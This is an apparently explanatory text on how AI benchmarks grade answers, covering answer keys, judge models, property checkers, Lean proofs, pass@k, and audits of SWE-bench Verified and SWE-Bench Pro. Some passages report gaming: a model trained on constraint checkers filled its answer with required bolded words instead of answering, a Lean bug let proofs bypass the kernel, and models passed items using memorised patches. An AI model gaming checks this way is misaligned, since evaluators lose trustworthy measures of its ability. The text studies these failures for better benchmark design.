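Checking the evidence for the intended answer doesn't rule out other correct answers. For *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025), 14 students spent more than 400 hours confirming that documents supported every clue, and 830 questions passed. *FineVerify* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) later examined 200 of these and found ten errors. Some keys failed to meet a condition in the question, and some questions had several fully supported answers. Zhao and colleagues found the errors by checking answers that models had proposed, so they could have missed correct answers that no model proposed, and the true error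 rate may be higher than 5%.

Designers can search systematically for other answers that fit the question. *K-BrowseComp* (2026), a Korean version of BrowseComp, reports a manual check of every specific answer from its test models that differed from the key. Chen, Yuan and colleagues have an agent search for competing answers before it sees the key. Finding none suggests that the answer is unique but doesn't prove it, because the agent may not have examined every candidate.

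### Answers that are hard to guess

A solver can also reach the right answer by luck. Suppose that a system knows the answers to a share *k* of the items and guesses the rest, with probability *g* of guessing correctly. Its expected score is

*k* + (1 − *k*) × *g*

A system that knows 60% of the answers and guesses the rest will score 70% on average on four-option questions, where *g*, the chance of guessing correctly, is 0.25. If *g* is 0.01, it will average 60.4%. Repeated attempts widen the difference. Ten independent guesses have a 94% chance of including the right answer when *g* is 0.25, but only about a 10% chance when *g* is 0.01.

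*FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Olsson, 2024) presents a set of research-level mathematics problems, each required to have less than a 1% chance of being guessed correctly without the mathematical work. Most answers are therefore large numbers or complex objects such as matrices, and reviewers check each problem for shortcuts.

The answer format makes such objects easy to submit. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* requires the system to write a Python function called `answer()` that takes no inputs and returns an object of a stated type, such as an integer or a symbolic expression. A script runs the function, which must finish within 30 seconds, and compares the result with the stored solution. The grader doesn't have to extract an answer from a paragraph, and a system can express a number with thousands of digits in one line of code. The key can still be wrong, however, and a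 June 2026 update addressed errors in 42% of the problems.

A large range of possible answers makes guessing harder only if the solver cannot narrow it down. If most problems of a certain type have the answer 0 or 1, allowing any integer makes little difference. Ballon and colleagues found a problem that asked for the smallest positive integer missing from every question at a particular mathematics competition. Nobody could work this out without the question papers, but GPT-5 correctly answered 22. It may have guessed or seen the problem during training, and comparing its answer with the key can't show which.

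Designers can also discourage guessing by subtracting *p* points for each wrong answer and giving zero for a blank. Guessing then raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is greater than *p*/(1 + *p*). With four options, a penalty of one third of a point reduces the expected gain from random guessing to zero. Wei and colleagues give the example of *p* = 9, where a system should answer only if it is more than 90% sure.

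### Multiple choice and free answers

A model can get a multiple-choice question right by guessing at random or by using clues in the options. Chandak and colleagues trained a small language model to pick the correct option without seeing the question.

| Benchmark | Random guessing | Accuracy without the question |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 25% | 39% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% |
| SuperGPQA | 10% | 34% |
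| MMMU-Pro (questions with images) | 10% | 51% |
| TruthfulQA v2 | 50% | 83% |

Adding options doesn't necessarily help. MMLU-Pro extended MMLU from four options to ten, partly with wrong answers written by a language model, and the small model's advantage over chance grew, apparently because wrong options have a recognisable style.

These figures show how much information the options contain, not how much of it ordinary models use. The small model had been trained specifically on this task. Without that training, it picked the right option on MMLU-Pro 23% of the time.

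A more direct test is whether a multiple-choice result predicts how a model does when it has to produce the answer itself. Chandak and colleagues checked this on the same hard mathematics problems on which a small model judge with the key, a method they call *answer matching*, had scored 0.97 for agreement. Multiple choice scored 0.26, where 0 is the level expected by chance. About 85% of its errors were false acceptances.

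Another method showed the model one option at a time and asked whether it was correct. This gave an overall score of about 50%, close to the 52% from answer matching. But agreement on individual problems was only 0.43, so the method often passed the wrong items.

Removing the options also changed several models' places on the leaderboard. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, scores fell by more than 20% across models, and the best model in this 2025 test reached only 60%. Answer matching cost no more overall than multiple choice, because models wrote longer responses when they were given options.

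Answer matching suits only questions with a single answer. Chandak and colleagues did not test whether a system could fool the judge, for example with deliberately vague responses. They suggest also reporting multiple-choice results, so that a high score only on free answers would raise suspicion.

### When the judge or the key is wrong

Omni-MATH contains 4,428 olympiad-level mathematics problems with stored answers. For a revised version, Omni-MATH-2, Ballon and colleagues had a mathematician read every problem twice. The audit led to edits in 647 problems (14.6%), many to repair formatting or restore missing information. The mathematician also tagged 247 problems (5.6%) as unsuitable for ordinary comparison with an answer key. Of these, 115 asked for a proof, 61 involved an image, 54 asked for an estimate and 25 were unusable for reasons such as duplication. Some problems had more than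 one tag.

The estimation problems show that an answer key can be correct but unsuited to the task. In one, contestants had to estimate how many numbers have a certain property, and the competition gave points for close estimates. GPT-5's estimate would have earned 18.44 out of 20 points, but the judge marked it wrong because it did not equal the exact answer.

Ballon and colleagues then tested five models on the 4,181 untagged problems and graded every answer with two judges: Omni-Judge, a model that the original benchmark's developers trained for grading, and GPT-5 mini, a general-purpose model.

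| Model tested | Score from Omni-Judge | Score from GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83.4% | 89.9% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 87.0% | 86.9% |
| GPT-5 | 83.5% | 84.5% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 77.5% | 83.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 74.9% | 79.3% |

Changing the judge moved Gemini 3 Pro from third place to first. For that model, the gap between the two judges' scores grew from 3.3 points on the easiest quarter of the problems to 12.0 on the hardest. The judges' scores for GPT-5 were only about one point apart, even though they disagreed on 338 of its answers, because most of those disagreements cancelled out.

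Two mathematicians examined 100 of the 338 disagreements. Excluding cases with a faulty problem or key, Omni-Judge was wrong 96.4% of the time, usually because it failed to recognise equivalent answers. In one case it rejected (3 + √93)/6 because the key was 1/2 + √93/6, although a symbolic checker could easily have confirmed that the two are equal. The 96.4% is not Omni-Judge's overall error rate, because it covers only disagreements over one model's answers. It also leaves out mistakes that both judges made. For example, GPT-5 correctly pointed out that 28 problems lacked necessary information, such as a diagram, but GPT-5 mini marked all 28 responses wrong and Omni-Judge marked 27 wrong.

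GPT-5 mini's own errors came mostly from following incorrect keys. One problem asked for all pairs of positive integers (*m*, *n*) such that *mn* − 1 divides *m*² + *n*². The key listed four pairs, but there are infinitely many. For example, (2, 9) works because 17 divides 85. GPT-5 gave the complete solution, but GPT-5 mini marked it wrong because it was instructed to treat the key as correct. Omni-Judge accepted the answer, but only because it got the comparison wrong. A better judge would not have fixed this item, but a short program testing the divisibility condition would have shown that the key was missing pairs.

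## Answers checked by their properties, without an answer key

The olympiad problem whose key listed only four pairs could be made gradable by asking for any one pair (*m*, *n*) with both numbers above 100 such that *mn* − 1 divides *m*² + *n*², rather than every pair that meets the divisibility condition. If a system answers (206, 987), the grader computes 206 × 987 − 1 = 203,321 and 206² + 987² = 1,016,605, and the second number is exactly five times the first. The grader doesn't need a list of correct pairs, which could be incomplete. A grader like this, which tests whether a response has the required properties, is called a *property checker*.

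### Easy to check, hard to find

Suppose an item describes 50 towns and 120 roads, and the solver must give each town one of three colours so that no road joins two towns of the same colour. A program can grade a response by checking that the towns at the two ends of each road have different colours, which takes 120 comparisons. Finding a colouring is much harder. There are 3⁵⁰ (about 7 × 10²³) ways to colour the towns, and although some methods are much better than trying them all, no known method is fast for every map. The designer can still guarantee that a solution exists by colouring the towns first and then drawing roads only between towns of different colours.

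The checker has to test every condition, including obvious ones. If it tested only the roads, it would accept a response that used 50 colours. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (Cook, 2024) gives differential equations as another case where checking is easy, because anyone can substitute a proposed solution into the equation. For *y*′ = 2*xy*, the function *y* = *e*^(*x*²) works, and so does any multiple of it, including *y* = 0. An item that doesn't exclude *y* = 0 would therefore give credit for a trivial answer.

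Many property checkers can confirm only one kind of answer. A valid colouring proves that the map can be coloured, but if a system answers that no colouring exists, the checker has nothing comparable to check.

Wei's 2025 essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* uses the term *asymmetry of verification* for the fact that some tasks, such as Sudoku, are much easier to check than to solve. Adding two 900-digit numbers has almost no asymmetry, because checking the sum takes about as much work as computing it. Other tasks are harder to check than to do. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli, but finding out whether it is healthy would take years. Wei adds that designers can make a task easier to check by doing work in advance, such as writing an answer key or software tests.

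Wei also proposes a "verifier's law": the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. The essay lists five conditions that make a task suitable for training:

- agreement on what a good solution is
- checks that take only seconds
- the capacity to check many solutions at once
- a close match between the result of the check and the quality of the solution
- a scale that ranks solutions from worse to better

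According to Wei, nearly all popular benchmarks of the past ten years meet the first four. Wei supports the law with this history and an argument about how neural networks learn, not with a measurement. The law still points to a problem for benchmark designers, because developers can use the same checker to train their models. The models then get better at whatever the checker tests, which may not be what the designer cared about.

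### Instructions that a program can check

*Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced IFEval, a benchmark built from instructions that a short program can check. It has 25 types of instruction, such as a minimum number of words, a required keyword, a fixed number of bullet points or a ban on commas. Each of its 541 prompts combines a request with one to three of these instructions. Zhou and colleagues screened out combinations that made no sense together. For example, it is hard to write five paragraphs within a 20-word limit.

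In November 2023, GPT-4 followed 83.6% of the individual instructions but followed every instruction in only 76.9% of the prompts. These are *strict* scores, meaning the response must pass exactly as written. For example, one instruction requires an email to end with "P.S. I do like the cake". If a model bolds that sentence, the asterisks that mark bold text make a literal comparison fail.

Zhou and colleagues therefore added a *loose* score. The program also tests the response with the asterisks, the first line and the last line removed, in every combination, and accepts it if any of the eight versions, including the original, passes. Dropping the first line can prevent the false rejection of a response that opens with a harmless "Sure, here it is:", but it can also cause a false acceptance by bringing a 60-word response under a 50-word limit. For GPT-4, the loose score raised the share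 of fully satisfied prompts by only 2.4 percentage points.

By 2025, even some models with two billion parameters scored above 80% on IFEval. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) argued in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* that most models had overfitted to its 25 types of instruction. The developers of Nemotron-4 340B had even generated training data from IFEval's list of instructions. Pyatkin and colleagues wrote 58 new types for IFBench, a benchmark of 300 prompts. One type requires a response to contain two statements for every question. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet both scored below 50% on IFBench.

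Some of that drop may be due to difficulty, because Pyatkin and colleagues deliberately included challenging constraints. One of their training experiments is better evidence of narrow learning. A model trained on IFEval's types of instruction but with different numbers, such as a limit of 20 to 40 sentences when the test used 1 to 20, consistently scored lower than one trained on the test's range.

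A response can also satisfy every constraint and still be useless. Pyatkin and colleagues trained Tülu 3, an eight-billion-parameter model, using the constraint checkers as the reward. They then tried combining this reward with a second model's rating of the response's overall quality. AlpacaEval 2 measures the quality of responses to general requests.

| Version of the model | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 |
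|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| Rewarded for meeting constraints | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| Rewarded for constraints and quality | 86.1 | 30 | 31.6 |

In an extreme case, a model had to work out how far a flower shop should cut its prices to maximise profit, in a response of at least 972 words with several highlighted sections and words such as "interview" and "shoulder". The model repeated the required words in bold, over and over, without attempting the question.

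An answer key would have caught this response, because the question about profit has a numerical answer. Designers can also add checks to catch such responses. *Jais 2* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic-centred models, describes an IFEval-style test that gives zero to any response that is incoherent, very repetitive or in the wrong language, however many instructions it follows. IFEval and IFBench apply their constraints to the response as a whole, while *LIFT* (2026) introduces a benchmark that also constrains content and particular parts of a response. These additions make an empty response less likely to pass, but most requests also involve qualities that no short program can test.

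### What a proof checker certifies

In mathematics, a program can check a whole argument. Lean is a language in which people and AI systems write statements and proofs as code. Its core program, the *kernel*, checks that the proof establishes the statement under Lean's rules of logic. Any valid proof passes, so the task designer doesn't need a reference proof.

The kernel checks the proof against the formal statement, not against the original problem in words. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives the example "Every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum". A correct translation must add that the set is not empty, which the English leaves unsaid. Without this condition, no system can prove the formal statement, which is false because an empty set has no point where a function could reach its maximum.

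Another translation swaps two phrases. The original means that there is a point *x* such that *f*(*y*) ≤ *f*(*x*) for every *y*. The altered version requires only that for every *y* there is some *x* with *f*(*y*) ≤ *f*(*x*), and choosing *x* = *y* proves it. The kernel would correctly accept this proof, and the system would get credit for a theorem it never proved.

A statement that looks right on paper can also mean something different in Lean because of Lean's conventions. For example, Lean defines 2/0 as 0, and in the natural numbers it defines 2 − 3 as 0.

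*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) audited five popular Lean benchmarks and their variants, about 10,000 problems. Automatic checks raised 4,833 warnings and proved the fault in 398 of them, for example by finding a counterexample to the supposed theorem. These totals don't give an error rate, because variants of a benchmark repeat many of the same problems. More than half of the 398 came from one benchmark, ProverBench, mostly because its files included axioms. Lean accepts an axiom without proof, so a solver could cite one instead of proving the result.

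Faulty statements can raise or lower scores. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 statements that were impossible to prove as written. Two provers had solved none of them, and after the corrections one solved three and the other solved two. On the benchmark ProofNet, some statements were weaker than the original problems, and repairing them lowered the pass rates. The AI system Aristotle solved Problem 124 from a list of questions by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but the formal version was weaker than Erdős intended, which nobody noticed until Aristotle found a trivial proof.

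Language models can help find such mismatches. On 92 problems with known labels, GPT-5.2 caught 91% of the faults, but only 24% of its warnings were right, so a person still has to check each statement it flags. This work is growing as AI systems produce more proofs. In October 2026, OpenAI released results on 372 open problems, 42% of them with a complete Lean certificate. Four days later, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) pointed out in *On mass-produced math* that people still had to compare the formal statements with the original problems.

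The software around the kernel needs checking too. A bug in older versions of Lean let a command report success without a kernel-checked proof, and at least three of the proofs credited to DeepSeek-Prover-V2 relied on it. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend using a corrected version, forbidding commands that bypass the kernel, and listing every axiom a proof uses.

### Problems that nobody has solved

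A property checker can also grade answers to problems that nobody has solved yet. The research organisation Epoch AI takes this approach in FrontierMath: Open Problems, a collection separate from the FrontierMath problems with stored answers. Each open problem has its own checking program, which Epoch AI calls a verifier.

One problem requires a *Hadamard matrix* of order 668, a grid of 668 rows and 668 columns in which every entry is 1 or −1 and any two rows agree in exactly half of their positions. A program can check a proposed grid in moments by comparing all 222,778 pairs of rows and confirming that each pair agrees in 334 places. There are 2^446,224 possible grids, too many to try them all.

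Some verifiers provide strong evidence instead of proof. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* gives the example of factoring very large integers within a time limit. Experts believe this would require a mathematical breakthrough, so success would be convincing, though it would not prove that the method always works.

Epoch AI tests its verifiers on problem variants that have known solutions. This doesn't guarantee that a verifier will recognise every solution to the real problem. According to its status log, Epoch AI expanded the collection to 50 problems in July 2026 but at the same time removed two because their verifiers would not detect correct solutions reliably enough. It later removed another problem because the required counterexample might be too large for the verifier to check.

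The need for a verifier also limits the mathematics that the benchmark can include. Most of its problems ask for a specific object or an algorithm, and they lean towards combinatorics and number theory. A verifier can usually confirm that an object exists but not that it doesn't. Epoch AI roughly estimates that 10% to 40% of the problems have no solution that a verifier could accept. If a system proved that one of these objects can't exist, mathematicians would have to check the proof.

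A verifier can establish that an answer is right, but someone has to investigate who found it. In August 2026, Epoch AI provisionally marked the Hadamard problem as solved by AI, after an Anthropic researcher reported a solution and credited three people and Claude. The same month, it marked a problem about the Mathieu group M23 as solved by humans, although AI had also contributed. One author said it would probably be impossible to separate the human reasoning from the AI's. In September, Epoch AI added a "human + AI" label and applied it to several problems.

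People also have to judge whether a solution matters. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* reported in March 2026 that AI had settled a 2019 conjecture by Will Brian and Paul Larson. Epoch AI dropped that problem in July because, in hindsight, it was not notable enough.

Epoch AI avoided Lean in this collection partly because some problems are hard to express in it, and partly to separate mathematical ability from skill at writing formal proofs. Its newer benchmark, *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026), does use Lean. It gave five AI systems 68 open Erdős problems, with a budget of $300 per problem. A system can either prove or disprove each conjecture, and the grader can check either answer. GPT-6 Astra solved 3% of the problems, and the other four solved none.

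### Scores without a fixed ceiling

A checker for the coloured map returns pass or fail. If the task is instead to find a short delivery route, the checker can confirm that the route is valid and then return its length as the score, and nobody needs to know the shortest possible route. Such *optimisation tasks* also meet Wei's fifth condition, because the score ranks solutions from worse to better.

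Press, Amos and colleagues (2025), in *AlgoTune*, have models write faster code for widely used computations such as file compression and encryption. The grader tests whether the new code produces correct outputs on inputs that the model hasn't seen, then compares its running time with that of existing code. A speedup of 2 means that it takes half as long. Epoch AI describes the overall score as the harmonic mean of the speedups on 154 tasks:

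score = *n* / (1/*s*₁ + 1/*s*₂ + ... + 1/*sₙ*)

With three speedups of 1, 1 and 10, the ordinary average is 4 but the harmonic mean is only 1.43. A model therefore can't get a high harmonic mean from one very large speedup and many failures.

In the original AlgoTune tests, Press and colleagues measured an average speedup of 1.58x. By March 2026, GPT-5.2 had reached 2.05x on the leaderboard. The 2025 models gained speed through surface-level changes and did not discover new algorithms. This can't be seen from the score, because halving the running time earns the same credit however a model does it.

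Timing adds noise that a map-colouring checker doesn't have, because the same program can run slightly faster or slower each time. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) reports that known good solutions to another speed benchmark, GSO, passed only 89 of 102 items because of variation in timing. For AlgoTune, the same project repeated each measurement ten times, kept the processors and memory fixed, and timed the reference code against itself. This should give a speedup close to 1, so a very different result would reveal a fault in the measurement.

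Raw scores from different optimisation tasks are hard to combine, since one may be a distance and another a number of goods produced. *ALE-Bench* (Imajuku, Horie and colleagues, 2025) uses 40 problems from past AtCoder Heuristic Contests, in which programmers compete to find the best solutions they can. A program scores each submission on hidden inputs, and the benchmark converts the submission's rank among the human contestants into a "performance" figure, usually between 0 and 3,500. Because the contestants' results are fixed, adding a new AI system doesn't change the figures of earlier ones.

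When Imajuku and colleagues tested models without an elaborate agent around them, the best, OpenAI's o3, averaged 1,044, against 1,260 for human contestants. Agents that could run many experiments soon did much better. In December 2025, an agent from the Japanese company Sakana AI entered a live four-hour AtCoder contest and beat all 804 human participants, at a cost of about $1,300. Its solution also outperformed the approach the problem's setters had in mind. But its rating across all the contests it had entered would have placed it only 66th among active users.

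Imajuku and colleagues expect ALE-Bench to remain useful after AI systems surpass the best humans, because the true optimum is out of reach and scores can keep rising. This is true of the raw scores but not of the performance figure, which depends on rank. Once a system beats every contestant on a problem, finding an even shorter route can't improve its rank, so evaluators would have to compare route lengths directly.

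## Unit tests and end-state checks

A checker for the coloured map can test every road, so it never accepts an invalid colouring. Most computer programs, however, have to work on more inputs than anyone could try, so graders test them on a sample. A *unit test* runs a small piece of software on a chosen input and compares the result with the correct one.

Suppose that an item asks for a Python function called `median`, which takes a list of numbers and returns the middle value, or the average of the two middle values when the list has an even length. Five lines are enough for a simple test:

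```
def test_median():
    assert median([5]) == 5
    assert median([3, 1, 2]) == 2
    assert median([2, 2, 9]) == 2
    assert median([4, 1, 3, 2]) == 2.5
```

If any comparison is false, the `assert` on that line stops the test and the response fails. A function that doesn't sort the list returns 1 for `[3, 1, 2]` and fails. A function that always picks a single value from the list fails on the last line. The test doesn't check how a function finds the median, so two responses with almost no code in common can both pass.

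The test can still make both kinds of grading error. Some functions sort the original list instead of a copy, which could break later code that uses the list. They pass because the test doesn't check for this side effect. If the designer added a check that `median([])` returns `None`, it would cause false rejections, because the instructions don't mention empty lists and many programmers would raise an error instead.

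### HumanEval

In 2021, researchers still graded most generated code by how closely its text matched a reference solution. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, argued for running the code instead. They released HumanEval, which has 164 Python problems with an average of 7.7 tests each. A system gets a function's name, its inputs and a short description, and has to write code that passes every test. One problem asks for the sum of the odd numbers in even positions, counting from zero, so [5, 8, 7, 1] gives 12.

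The researchers also compared the text of programs from their own model, Codex, with the reference solutions. Programs that failed the tests often resembled the reference solution more closely than programs that passed. This is unsurprising because changing one `<` to `>` can break a program while leaving its text almost the same.

Chen and colleagues wrote the problems by hand because Codex had trained on public code, which contained solutions to many published problems. They ran the responses in a sandbox, an isolated environment that keeps a faulty or malicious program from damaging the machine. With one attempt per problem, Codex solved 28.8%, while GPT-3, a general model without special training on code, solved none. With 100 attempts, Codex solved 70.2%.

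### One success or every success

A score of 70.2% means little unless the reader knows how many attempts the system had at each item. The usual measure is *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at an item passes. Estimating this from exactly *k* attempts per item gives a result that depends heavily on luck. Chen and colleagues instead ran a larger number of trials per item, *n*, and counted the number that passed, *c*. They then calculated how often a random choice of *k* of those trials would include at least one pass.

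There are C(*n*, *k*) ways to choose *k* trials from *n*, where C(*n*, *k*) = *n*! / (*k*! (*n* − *k*)!). A choice with no passes has to come entirely from the *n* − *c* failed trials, and there are C(*n* − *c*, *k*) of those. Subtracting their share from 1 gives

pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

If a system passes 3 of 10 trials and *k* is 5, there are C(10, 5) = 252 ways to choose 5 trials, and C(7, 5) = 21 of them contain only failures. So pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or 0.917. The benchmark's score is the average pass@5 over all items.

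Treating the observed pass rate, 0.3, as the system's true chance of success gives estimates of pass@5 that are too low on average. Five attempts would then all fail with probability 0.7⁵, which puts pass@5 at only 0.832. To see the bias in a small case, suppose that the true chance is 0.5 and an evaluator runs two trials to estimate pass@2, which is really 0.75.

| Passes in two trials | How often | Shortcut | Exact formula |
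|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.75 | 1 |
| 2 | 25% | 1 | 1 |
| Average | | 0.625 | 0.75 |

The shortcut amounts to drawing trials with replacement, so it can count the same failed trial twice. Chen and colleagues proved that the exact formula is right on average, and found that some of the shortcut's error remains even with more than five times as many trials as *k*.

A high pass@k is useful only to someone who can tell which attempt worked. A version of Codex with further training solved 77.5% of the problems when the researchers used the unit tests to pick the best of 100 attempts, but only 44.5% when they picked the attempt to which the model gave the highest average probability.

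For an agent that issues refunds, one success in five attempts is no comfort to the other four customers. The suitable measure there is *pass^k*, the chance that all *k* attempts succeed. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that succeeds 75% of the time, which has only a 42% chance of succeeding three times in a row (0.75³). The same counting argument gives an estimate from *n* trials:

pass^k = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

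With 3 passes in 10 trials, pass^2 is 3/45, or about 0.07, while pass@2 is 1 − 21/45, or about 0.53.

These measures can distinguish systems that have the same score on single attempts. A system that always solves half of the items and never solves the rest scores 50% on pass@1, pass@3 and pass^3. A system with a 50% chance of solving each item on any attempt also has a pass@1 of 50%, but its pass@3 is 87.5% and its pass^3 is 12.5%.

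### What happened when researchers added tests

Seven or eight tests per problem can miss many bugs. In *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023), Liu, Xia and colleagues describe a problem where the function must return the elements two lists share, sorted and without duplicates. ChatGPT's function sorted the shared elements and then converted them to a set, which doesn't preserve order in Python. The results still came out in order on HumanEval's few test inputs, so the function passed.

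Liu and colleagues built EvalPlus to catch such bugs. ChatGPT first generated about 30 inputs for each problem, which were meant to be difficult. A program then made many more by changing these slightly, for example by adding one to a number or deleting an item from a list. The reference solution supplied the correct output for each new input. They report that the average number of tests per problem rose from 9.6 to 764.

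| Model | Original tests | With added tests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 88.4% | 76.2% |
| ChatGPT | 73.2% | 63.4% |
| WizardCoder-CodeLlama | 73.2% | 64.6% |
| Phind-CodeLlama | 71.3% | 67.1% |

GPT-4 lost 12.2 points and ChatGPT lost 9.8. Two open models that had not beaten ChatGPT on the original tests now beat it, so the weak tests had distorted the ranking as well as the scores.

This method depends on a correct reference solution, because a bug in it produces wrong expected outputs. Liu and colleagues found defects in 18 of HumanEval's 164 reference solutions. One function for checking dates lacked a pair of brackets and rejected 31 December 1999, an error the original tests had missed. Generated inputs can also be unfair, such as a negative number in a problem that makes sense only for positive ones, so the researchers wrote conditions that every input had to meet for 83 problems.

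Most of the extra tests were redundant. Liu and colleagues selected a small set of tests that ran the same parts of the reference code and caught the same planted bugs and the same wrong answers from other models as the full set. With about 16 tests per problem, GPT-4 scored 78.0%, close to the 76.2% from the full set. A designer with limited time therefore gains much more from finding inputs that expose different mistakes than from adding more tests.

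HumanEval's problems are small and old by current standards, but researchers still use them. *CodeChat-Eval* (2026), which tests how models revise code over a conversation, takes problems from HumanEval and MBPP, a similar collection, and grades the models' code with the EvalPlus tests.

### SWE-bench and real repairs

Programmers spend much of their time changing large existing programs, not writing ten-line functions. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) is a benchmark built from this kind of work. On GitHub, a website where programmers share code, users report bugs and request features in posts called *issues*. Programmers submit fixes as *pull requests*, which often include new tests to show that the fixes work.

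The researchers collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. They selected accepted pull requests that resolved an issue and changed the project's tests. They then ran the new tests on the code before and after each fix, and kept a pull request only if at least one test went from failing to passing. This left 2,294 items.

One sound item comes from SymPy, a library for algebra. A user reported that a function for reading formulas crashed on the text `(2*x)/(x-1)`. The system being tested gets the report and the project's code as it was before the fix, and has to produce a *patch*, a set of edits. It never sees the tests. The grader applies the patch and runs two groups of tests:

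- *fail-to-pass* tests, which failed before the original fix and passed after it, such as a check that the function now reads `(2*x)/(x-1)` correctly
- *pass-to-pass* or regression tests, which passed both before and after, and check that the patch hasn't broken anything else

The patch has to pass all the tests. The median item has 51 regression tests, but only 40% of items have more than one fail-to-pass test, so on most items a single test checks whether the system has fixed the reported problem.

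The grader doesn't compare the patch with the original programmer's, so in principle any working repair can pass. Claude 2, the best model that Jimenez and colleagues tested in 2023, resolved only 1.96% of the issues.

Some of the failures were unavoidable. In one item, a user of the scikit-learn library noticed that a function ignored its `copy` setting and asked, "Is there anything I am missing?" The hidden test requires the function to issue a warning in the exact words that the project's programmers had agreed on in a discussion the system can't see. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) uses this item to illustrate why the company worked with the benchmark's creators to screen the benchmark's tasks.

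OpenAI hired 93 Python developers to review 1,699 SWE-bench items. Three developers rated each item separately, and a serious complaint from any of them was enough to remove it. In 38.3% of items, at least one developer thought the issue was too vague, and in 61.1%, at least one thought the tests might reject valid solutions. The screening removed 68.3% of the items. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 of the remaining items.

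GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on the new one. Some of the gain could have come from easier items, but OpenAI found that scores also rose among items that reviewers had judged equally difficult, as one would expect after removing items that nobody could pass.

The screening looked successful for some time. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, estimated that only 5% to 10% of the remaining items were faulty. They examined 40 of the 85 items that none of the top five systems had solved and judged 14 invalid. They based their estimate on applying this rate to the other unsolved items and to those that only one or two systems had solved.

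### The February 2026 audit

The top score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months to early 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an investigation into whether the models or the items were responsible for the slow progress. At least six experienced software engineers independently examined each of the 138 items that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and another team rechecked every problem they reported.

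The engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 items. In 35.5% of the items, the tests were too strict and enforced details of one implementation. In 18.8%, the tests checked for functions that the instructions didn't mention. Another 5.1% had other faults.

An item from pylint, a tool that analyses Python code, shows how a test can be too strict. Pylint includes a program that draws diagrams of code, and a user filed an issue saying that the diagrams left out type information. If the code declared that `a` was a string, the user wanted to see `a : String`. The programmer who fixed this wrote a helper function named `get_annotation`, and the new test file begins by importing it. That name doesn't appear in the issue, so a system could produce correct diagrams and still fail. Without a function of that name, the test file stops with an error before it checks any diagrams.

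*SWE-Factory* (2025) calls such cases "error2pass" because the tests can't run at all before the fix. It recommends leaving them out of benchmarks, since they can make models look less capable than they are. A designer can detect them automatically by checking whether a test fails on a comparison or stops earlier because something is missing.

The tests for one SymPy item cover more than its instructions do. The function `nthroot_mod` finds numbers *x* for which *xⁿ* and a given number leave the same remainder after division by *p*. The reported issue is that the function misses the solution *x* = 0. For example, 0 should be among the answers when the given number is 17², *n* is 5 and *p* is 17, because 17² and 0⁵ are both divisible by 17. The original pull request fixed this and two other issues, and also made the function work when *p* is not prime. The benchmark's instructions include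 only the issue about zero, but its tests cover all three. Models often fixed the issue about zero but failed on the other two.

The 59.4%, or 82 items, applies only to the items OpenAI audited, which it chose because a strong model had trouble with them. Even if the 362 items outside the audit were all sound, 16% of the benchmark would be faulty, well above Brand and Denain's estimate. They had found faults in 35% of the hard items they examined. OpenAI's rate is probably higher partly because six or more engineers studied each item.

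Models were passing some of the faulty items, although such items ought to cap even the best systems' scores. GPT-5.2 solved 31 items that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One of them, from the web framework Django, requires a new setting called `edit_only`, but the instructions don't give that name. GPT-5.2's written reasoning referred to Django having added a setting with this name around version 4.1.

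The company then had GPT-5 question three models to see what they remembered of the benchmark. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce some original fixes or the exact wording of some instructions. This made the strict tests more damaging than if they had only added noise to the scores, because a model that had memorised the original patch could supply the unstated name, while a model that solved the problem independently would fail. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead.

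### The July 2026 audit

The company Scale AI designed SWE-Bench Pro knowing about the problem of hidden names. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) describes three measures that should have prevented it. People rewrote each issue and listed specific requirements based on what the tests would check. The instructions named any particular classes or functions that the tests used. Reviewers also removed tests that were irrelevant or too broad. The benchmark has 1,865 items, of which 731 are public. Its repairs are typically larger than those in SWE-bench, averaging 107 lines across four files.

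On the public items, the top score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then reported a second audit in July 2026. An automatic filter read the instructions, the tests and models' earlier attempts, and flagged 286 of the 731 items as possibly broken. The flagged items then went through two separate reviews.

In one review, AI agents studied each flagged item several times. They could run the tests and read the surrounding code, which helped them tell real gaps in the instructions from details that a programmer could work out by looking at the project. A researcher read the agents' summaries and made the final decision. This process found 200 broken items, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the other review, five software engineers examined each item and formed an opinion before seeing the automatic analysis. They found 249 broken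 items, or 34.1%. The faults fell into four main groups:

- tests that enforced unstated details of the implementation
- instructions that left out requirements the tests checked and that a solver couldn't reasonably infer
- tests that covered too little, so incomplete repairs could pass
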